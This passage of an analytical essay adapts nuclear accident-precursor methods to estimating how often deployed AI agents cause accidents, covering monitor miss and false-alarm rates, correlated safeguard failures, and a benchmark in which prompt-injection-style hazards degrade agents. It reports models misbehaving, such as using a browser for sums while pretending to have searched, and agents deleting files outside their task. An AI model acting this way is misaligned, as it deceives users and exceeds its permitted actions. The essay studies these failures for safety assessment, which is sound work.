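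The simulation worked fairly well for common misbehaviour. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. If those rates applied to 1.2 billion episodes a week, the forecast would be about 20,000 cases a week and the true number about 420,000.

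Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within a deployment than between successive deployments, though updates to system prompts may explain some of this variation. Even a few weeks of clean exposure may therefore mix periods with different rates.

Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. In real traffic, assuming one episode per user per week, such a failure would occur about 120 times a week, and the difficulty would be recognising it.

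### Finding ten events among a billion episodes

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, measures both a monitor's miss rate and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless behaviour that it flags. Suppose a billion episodes contain ten real events. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ would raise about 100,000 false alarms, so even if it caught all ten events, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

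A billion episodes is less than a week of ChatGPT traffic under the earlier assumption. The reviewers who started the nuclear programme read about 19,400 reports to cover eleven years. At five minutes per alarm, 100,000 alarms would take more than 8,000 hours to review, or a week's work for about 200 people.

Checking only a sample doesn't solve the problem, because 1,000 randomly chosen alarms would contain 0.1 real events on average. If reviewers instead check every alarm but wrongly confirm one false alarm in 1,000, they will report about 110 events, only ten of them real.

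A second monitor could check the alarms from the first. If it also flagged one harmless episode in 10,000 and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about 10 false alarms would remain. If the errors had a correlation of 0.34, the figure for AI judges from different model families, about 34,000 would remain. A stricter alarm threshold would also cut false alarms, but the monitor would miss more real events, and the upper bound from a clean record would rise.

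Missing files and users' complaints can reveal some events without anyone judging the conversation. These signals work best for accidents, because a near miss does no harm and so leaves fewer traces.

Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability in live traffic as an early warning, since it could rise before any harmful output appeared. However, the developer must already know which behaviour to measure.

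### What operators report and what developers publish

US law requires reactor operators to file event reports, whether or not any harm followed. The reports have a standard format with detailed guidelines. The NRC asks the operator about anything unclear, according to Sattison. From 1984, the rules also required a detailed report on every event involving an emergency reactor shutdown.

Even with this system, the analysts in 1990 identified 28 precursors but listed another 53 events as potentially significant and either impractical to analyse or lacking information. By 1997 they listed no such events. The NRC could at least count the events it had not analysed, because it had reports of them.

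Williams and colleagues publish rates, measured by OpenAI's own graders, for categories that OpenAI defined. Most of these rates exclude ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, OpenAI's coding agent, conversations with attached files, and users who did not allow their data to be used. Several of these exclusions protect privacy, but they also remove many of the settings in which an agent could do serious damage. A separate experiment gives rates for the coding agent, based on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using it, but does not cover customers.

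An outsider can learn from such rates whether a known behaviour is becoming more common. But the rates don't describe individual events, so the outsider can't tell which safeguards worked, place a near miss on an event tree or check whether two failures had the same cause. For precursor analysis, a few hundred detailed reports could be more useful than a precise rate.

The study's audit for new kinds of misalignment found none in GPT-5.4's real traffic, but its preregistered detection limit was about 0.003% of conversations. At 1.2 billion episodes a week, a new behaviour just below that limit could still occur about 36,000 times a week.

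Williams and colleagues at OpenAI fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, then published the errors, including the 21-fold one. Reactor reporting does not require this. They also showed that outsiders can repeat part of the exercise with WildChat. Predictions from those public conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. WildChat consists of chats from 2023 and 2024, so it is little help with agents.

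### Harms that add up and accidents that need a coincidence

Multiplying the average harm per episode by the number of episodes gives the right total when each episode does its harm separately. If an assistant reveals a user's password once per million episodes, a billion episodes expose about 1,000 passwords, and the total harm is roughly 1,000 times the average harm from one leak. The total is the same whether or not the leaks happen on the same day.

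Suppose 10,000 companies each run 100 agents, and every agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of making a harmful change. The agents will make about 88,000 harmful changes a year. This total is the relevant number if each change does a little damage, but other accidents need several things to go wrong together.

But suppose a company can repair one or two harmful changes, and an accident occurs only if three of its agents fail in the same hour. There are 161,700 ways to choose three agents out of 100. If the agents fail independently, the expected number of accidents is

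161,700 × (10⁻⁵)³ × 10,000 companies × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.014 a year,

or one in about 70 years. If instead one failure in 1,000 comes from a trigger that makes all 100 agents at a company fail at once, there will be nearly one accident a year. The total number of harmful changes is still 88,000, so an analyst who counted only those would see no difference between the two cases.

Doubling the number of companies doubles the number of accidents, whether the failures are independent or share a trigger. If each company instead doubles its agents to 200, accidents from independent failures become about eight times as frequent, because there are about eight times as many groups of three agents. Accidents from the shared trigger don't become more frequent unless the trigger does, because it already disabled far more than three agents.

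## Estimating an accident rate when the assumptions fail

Precursors can still yield an accident rate for an AI system, but errors in the assumptions can change the answer by a factor of several hundred. Suppose a developer's agent runs 100 million episodes a day and misbehaves in one per million, for instance by deleting files outside its task. A monitor misses 1% of these cases. A reviewer at the customer's company has to approve whatever the monitor lets through, and misses 10% of the bad cases. If the two safeguards fail independently, the agent causes

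10⁸ × 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 accidents a day,

or one every ten days.

### Adding up the scores

The simplest precursor-based estimator adds up the conditional accident probabilities of all the recorded events and divides by exposure:

accident rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, show that this sum overestimates the rate. An average day of the agent's work illustrates the reason:

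| What happened to the misbehaviour | Cases a day | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor caught it | 99 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| Monitor missed it, reviewer caught it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Both missed it | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All cases | 100 | | 0.289 |

The sum is nearly three times the true rate. Each row alone is close to 0.1, so adding them counts the same risk three times. If the monitor misses a share m and the reviewer misses a share r, the sum is too high by a factor of 3 − m − r. If the reviewer also checked the cases that the monitor had blocked, the factor would be 3.8, close to the factor of four in the earlier reactor example.

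The method in the first precursor report could also count the same risk twice. According to the NRC, it scored failed safety systems by the number of initiating events expected while they were down, and it scored initiating events by the chance that the safety systems would fail. Suppose the agent's monitor misses 1% of cases because it is offline for 14 minutes a day. An analyst would expect one misbehaviour in that time and score the outage at about 0.1 accidents. Scoring the misbehaviours as well would raise the sum to about 0.39.

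The sum can also be too low, because an accident sequence that produced no precursor during the period adds nothing to it. The NRC report on 1980 and 1981 discusses what could make the estimate too low or too high.

A few severe events can dominate the sum of conditional probabilities. In Sattison's figures for 1985, one precursor had a conditional probability of at least 10⁻². If every precursor is assigned the lowest probability in its band, that one accounts for 84% of the year's total, and the total is more than four times that of 1984 or 1986. The programme's reports for those three years gave the number of precursors in each band but no average accident frequency.

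By then the nuclear industry body INPO had already disputed the programme's first estimate, concluding in 1982 that it was thirty times too high. The NRC (1983) explains that INPO had included reactor-years up to 1982 but no precursors from 1979 to 1982, which lowers the rate automatically. INPO had also allowed for the expected effect of repairs after Three Mile Island. That choice is easier to defend, because a forecast should describe the plants as they will run.

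In reply to a request from October 1991, NRC staff expressed more confidence in the trend of the sum than in the accident rate it implied. A constant bias cancels out when an analyst compares two years. In the invented case, the bias would be a factor of 2.9 with a monitor that misses 1% and 2.6 with one that misses 30%, so it would hardly distort the comparison. Sattison objected to reading trends because the programme had also changed its models and selection rules. Around 2005, the NRC's list of the programme's aims included measuring trends in risk and partially checking the scenarios that risk assessments predict, but not estimating an absolute accident frequency.

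### Alternatives to the sum

Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson proposed alternative estimators in 1990, 1993 and 1994 respectively. Cooke and Goossens had studied precursor analysis for chemical plants, while Abramson used the conditional probabilities that the nuclear programme already calculated. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a 1998 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, applied all three estimators and the simple sum to the precursors from 1990 to 1993 to assess how much the sum's bias matters in practice. Because nobody knows the true core damage frequency, the paper could only compare the estimators with one another and discuss bias on purely theoretical grounds.

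A simulation avoids this problem because the researcher sets the true rate. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) used simulation to assess several estimators. But a simulated plant follows the researcher's assumptions, so an estimator that performs well in the simulation may still perform poorly if real safeguards fail together in ways the simulation left out.

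Johnson and Rasmuson propose a Bayesian estimate that uses successes as well as failures. In the invented case, it would use the monitor's 99 catches as well as its one miss. Johnson and Rasmuson also suggest describing how close a period came to an accident by giving the probability, based on the record, that at least one accident would occur in that period. For the agent, that probability is 63% over ten days if the accident rate is 0.1 a day.

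Double counting is a minor problem compared with dependence. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of test cases but 30% of what this agent actually does wrong, because the two share blind spots. The true rate is then 100 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 accidents a day. Out of 100 cases, the monitor catches 70, the reviewer catches 27 and three get past both. An analyst who still believes the test result could get very different answers from the same day:

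| Method | Estimated accidents a day (true rate: 3) |
|---|---|
| Multiply the misbehaviours by the tested miss rates | 0.1 |
| Add up the scores of all cases, using the tested miss rates | 5.8 |
| Multiply the reviewer's catches by 0.1/0.9 | 3 |

The biased sum is wrong by a factor of two and the multiplication by a factor of 30. The sum is more accurate because it includes the cases that the monitor actually missed, rather than an assumed number of them.

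The reviewer's catches give the best estimate. For every nine bad cases the reviewer catches, one gets through, regardless of how often the agent misbehaves or how many cases the monitor misses. This method depends on the reviewer's miss rate. If the reviewer misses 30% of the cases that fooled the monitor, 27 catches imply about 12 accidents rather than 3.

### Putting dependence into the prior

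Before launch, the developer has no catches to count and must judge how well test results carry over to real use. Reactor analysts have a similar problem, because most of their data on safety systems come from tests. Yi and Bier's *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) considers a safety system's probability of failure under normal conditions and during an accident. The accident affects the system, so the two probabilities usually differ, but they are almost certainly correlated because both depend on the same components.

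A Bayesian analysis therefore needs a joint prior for both probabilities. Yi and Bier build it with a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. The analyst can first decide which values are plausible for each probability, and then how strongly the two depend on each other. Yi and Bier demonstrate this on hypothetical precursor data.

The agent's monitor also has two miss rates, one in tests and one on real misbehaviour. Suppose that before testing, the developer thinks the test rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and the real rate equally likely to be 3% or 30%. The copula then determines how often the two low values occur together, and likewise the two high ones. Tests show that the test rate is 1%. Later the developer finds ten real cases without relying on the monitor, and learns that the monitor missed three of them:

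| Link between test rate and real rate | Chance that the real rate is 30%, after tests | Expected accidents a day, after tests | Expected accidents a day, after the ten real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.65 | 2.97 |
| Low goes with low and high with high 80% of the time | 20% | 0.84 | 2.90 |
| Low always goes with low and high with high | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the 80% link, the good test result halves the expected number of accidents, but ten real cases are enough to outweigh it. In the bottom row, the developer has ruled out a real rate of 30% in advance, so no amount of evidence can raise its probability above zero. Multiplying the tested miss rates has the same problem, because it assumes the real rate equals the test rate.

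The developer can include dependence between two safeguards in the prior in the same way. The reviewer has one miss rate for cases the monitor would catch and another for cases the monitor misses. These rates are probably correlated but not equal, so the developer shouldn't simply use one in place of the other.

*Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) also treats the parameters of the prior as uncertain. It demonstrates the method on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig accident and argues that the results are more consistent than those of ordinary Bayesian analysis.

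### Which measurement helps most

Now suppose the developer releases a new version that may misbehave five times as often as the old one or only a fifth as often. There will be 0.02 accidents a day if it misbehaves less and the monitor misses 1%, but 15 a day if it misbehaves more and the monitor misses 30%.

| What the developer learns | Possible accidents a day | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
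| Nothing yet | 0.02 to 15 | 750 |
| The new version misbehaves in one episode per million | 0.1 to 3 | 30 |
| The monitor misses 30% of real cases | 0.6 to 15 | 25 |
| The monitor misses 1% of real cases | 0.02 to 0.5 | 25 |
| 30 cases a day get past the monitor | 3 | 1 |

Measuring the monitor's miss rate narrows the range slightly more than measuring the misbehaviour rate. In practice, the advantage is larger, because the misbehaviour rate is easier to learn after launch. The monitor catches between 70% and 99% of cases, so staff can use its confirmed catches to estimate the misbehaviour rate to within a factor of about 1.4, provided that they can tell real alarms from false ones. They can't estimate the miss rate this way, because misses raise no alarm.

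Thirty real cases would be enough to tell the two miss rates apart. A monitor that misses 1% would miss 0.3 of them on average, and one that misses 30% would miss nine. The developer has to find these cases without the monitor's help. Reading episodes at random is impractical because it would take about 30 million episodes to find 30 cases. Reports from customers' reviewers are a better source.

Those reports also give the number of cases that got past the monitor, which is the most useful measurement because it combines the misbehaviour rate and the monitor's miss rate. If reviewers catch 27 cases in one day, the 95% interval for the accident rate is about 2 to 4.4 accidents a day. This assumes that the cases are independent, that reviewers miss 10% of the cases and that they report everything they catch. If they report only half of what they catch, the estimate will be half what it should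 be.

At 3 accidents a day, a developer could count them, as long as they are visible. The calculation is most useful before launch, and for accidents that are very rare or leave no trace.

Even a 750-fold range can settle a decision. If the developer will accept no more than one accident a year, the new version needs better safeguards, because even the lowest estimate implies about seven. If 20 accidents a day are acceptable because customers can easily undo the damage, the developer can go ahead.

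### When hazards combine

Building an accident sequence from separately measured steps assumes that each step works the same way in combination as on its own. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps, including email, text messages and payments. They added up to four hazards to each task:

- a message from someone other than the user that asks for a change to the task
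- text in a record that tells the agent to do something unrelated
- a request to make changes in an app the task doesn't require
- an error that leaves unclear whether an action, such as a payment, went through

The models did each task with no hazard, with each hazard alone, and with all the hazards that suited the task. In the combined runs, 18.9% of the recorded failures matched no failure in the corresponding single-hazard runs. An analyst who had only tested each hazard separately might have left these failures out of the event tree.

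Lia and Dipta call the 18.9% an upper bound because they cannot always observe the underlying outcome directly. Chance may also account for some of it. If a hazard triggers a failure in half of all runs of a task, half of the failures in combined runs will have no match in a single-hazard run, even if the hazards don't interact.

Together, the hazards did less damage than expected from testing each one separately. On average, the models completed 69.5% of tasks without hazards and 31.3% with all of them. If each hazard had reduced successes independently of the others, the average would have fallen to 21.4%. All 16 models completed more tasks than they would have under independence. Lia and Dipta suggest that different hazards often cause the same tasks to fail.

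That can't fully explain the results for four of the models, which did better with all the hazards than with the outsider's message alone. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, completed 45.6% of tasks with only that message and 56.0% with all the hazards. Perhaps several strange requests at once made it more cautious.

Separate measurements can therefore miss failures and overstate their total. The failures here were failed tasks in a simulation, not accidents, and the measured effects depend on how Lia and Dipta worded and placed each hazard. Still, the developer in the invented case would do better to test the agent, monitor and reviewer together on the same episodes than to combine their separate scores.

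### The case for rough numbers

People who want to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI mostly accept these criticisms. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* compares modelling a modern AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. It accepts that analysts can't calculate an AI system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts the way they can for a power grid.

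It proposes giving estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and writing down the evidence and assumptions behind each one. The estimate for the invented case would span four tenfold bands, from 0.01–0.1 accidents a day up to 10–100. That is very imprecise, but the written assumptions would include the claim that the monitor misses 1% of real cases, which a critic could test.

The best argument for this approach is that a developer who releases an agent has accepted some accident rate, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for safety standards, defines risk by the probability of harm as well as its severity. A method that leaves out probability can't show whether a risk in this sense is acceptable.

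But wide bands don't protect against a wrong assumption. An assessor who trusted the monitor's test results would estimate 0.1 accidents a day for the old version and might allow a factor of ten either way. The true rate of 3 would still be outside that range.

### The case for studying the whole system

Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for ways a system can become unsafe, without assigning probabilities to them. Its supporters argue that accidents often come from interactions between parts, which an analyst can miss by studying each part separately. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* explains that the analyst considers every command or intervention in the system and asks how it could cause harm if it is not given, is given, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough.

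The 1% miss rate covers the familiar failure, in which the agent's monitor doesn't block a forbidden command. But the monitor could also correctly block a forbidden command halfway through moving a database and leave the customer's data split between two places. The calculation of 0.1 accidents a day would count this as a success, even though the customer lost data.

A precise probability is of little use if nobody has thought of the scenario that causes the accident. The STPA paper cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google concluded that discovering the defects they found at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. By contrast, the AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic way to look for hazards.

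STPA's weakness is that it can't estimate how often a scenario will occur. It would produce the same list of scenarios for an agent that causes 0.02 accidents a day as for one that causes 15. The paper recommends STPA as a complement to existing evaluations and suggests that the scenarios it finds could improve risk assessments.

### The objection to a constant accident rate

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *On the Optimistic Bias of Core Damage Frequency*, object to the usual way of calculating an accident rate, even for nuclear reactors. Analysts multiply the rate of initiating events, λ, by the share of time in which the safeguards are unavailable. The correct factor is the share of initiating events that occur while the safeguards are unavailable. The two shares may differ, since a safeguard may be more or less likely to be unavailable when an initiating event occurs than at a random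 time.

They express the difference as a covariance:

accident rate = λ × average unavailability + average covariance between unavailability and the rate of initiating events.

If emergencies are more likely when the safeguards are down, the covariance is positive and the usual estimate is too low. Wortman and colleagues also worry about events that disable the safeguards. At Fukushima Daiichi, flooding disabled 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators.

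They add that a constant rate may not exist, because it requires the plant and its surroundings to settle into a steady state. The climate changes, and one earthquake can trigger others. Engineers also keep finding and removing ways for the plant to fail, which makes the past a worse guide to the future. They see no way to correct the bias, because there are no data on how safeguards perform when accidents begin. They conclude that regulators should set specific safety requirements instead. For an AI agent, one such requirement could be that it may delete files only if a backup exists.

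The invented case closely matches their concern about dependence. The gap between the monitor's miss rates in tests and on real misbehaviour accounts for 2.9 of the 3 accidents a day. Frequent model updates make a steady state even less likely for AI than for reactors.

Their claim that the usual figure can never be too high is less convincing. They argue that the covariance can't be negative because an initiating event will not repair a broken safeguard. But operators may postpone risky work while a safeguard is out of service, which would make initiating events rarer at those times. Nuclear analysts also model fires and earthquakes separately, along with the equipment damage these cause, so their estimates already allow for some of the dependence between initiating events and safeguard failures.

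The lack of data is also less of a problem for common AI failures. If an agent misbehaves 100 times a day, its developer has 100 chances a day to see how the safeguards perform when they are needed. For a catastrophe that no agent has come close to causing, the lack of data is as serious a problem as it is for reactors.

### What would settle the dispute

The three positions differ on what to do with an estimated accident rate when nobody knows how wrong it is. Supporters of probabilistic assessment would publish it with wide uncertainty bands and stated assumptions. Supporters of STPA would work on finding more accident scenarios instead. Wortman and colleagues would keep the estimate out of regulation. None of these positions depends on multiplying separately measured failure rates. The dispute matters most for rare catastrophes, because for frequent, visible accidents a few weeks of counting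 would show whether the estimate was right.

Developers could test whether rough estimates are useful by publishing their bands before a release and comparing them with the rates observed afterwards. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did something similar for common misbehaviour, and their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. If real rates fell outside the bands much more often than the assessors expected, even wide bands would be misleading. Accurate bands for common failures would support the use of rough estimates, but they would not prove that the same assessors can estimate rare failures.

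Two teams could test the case for STPA by analysing the same agent before launch, one with event trees and the other with STPA. If most later incidents followed scenarios that only the STPA team had found, better probabilities for the other team's list would not have helped. If both teams had listed the scenarios behind most incidents but the developer had fixed less important ones first, estimates of likelihood would have been useful.

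Wortman and colleagues' objection holds only if the bias is unpredictable. A developer could check this by comparing a monitor's miss rate on real misbehaviour with its miss rate in tests, across many model versions. If the real rate was always about 30 times the test rate, the developer could correct for it. If the real rate was 3 times the test rate for one version and 80 times for the next, no standard correction would work, and the developer could only guess a new version's accident rate until that version had failures of its own to count.
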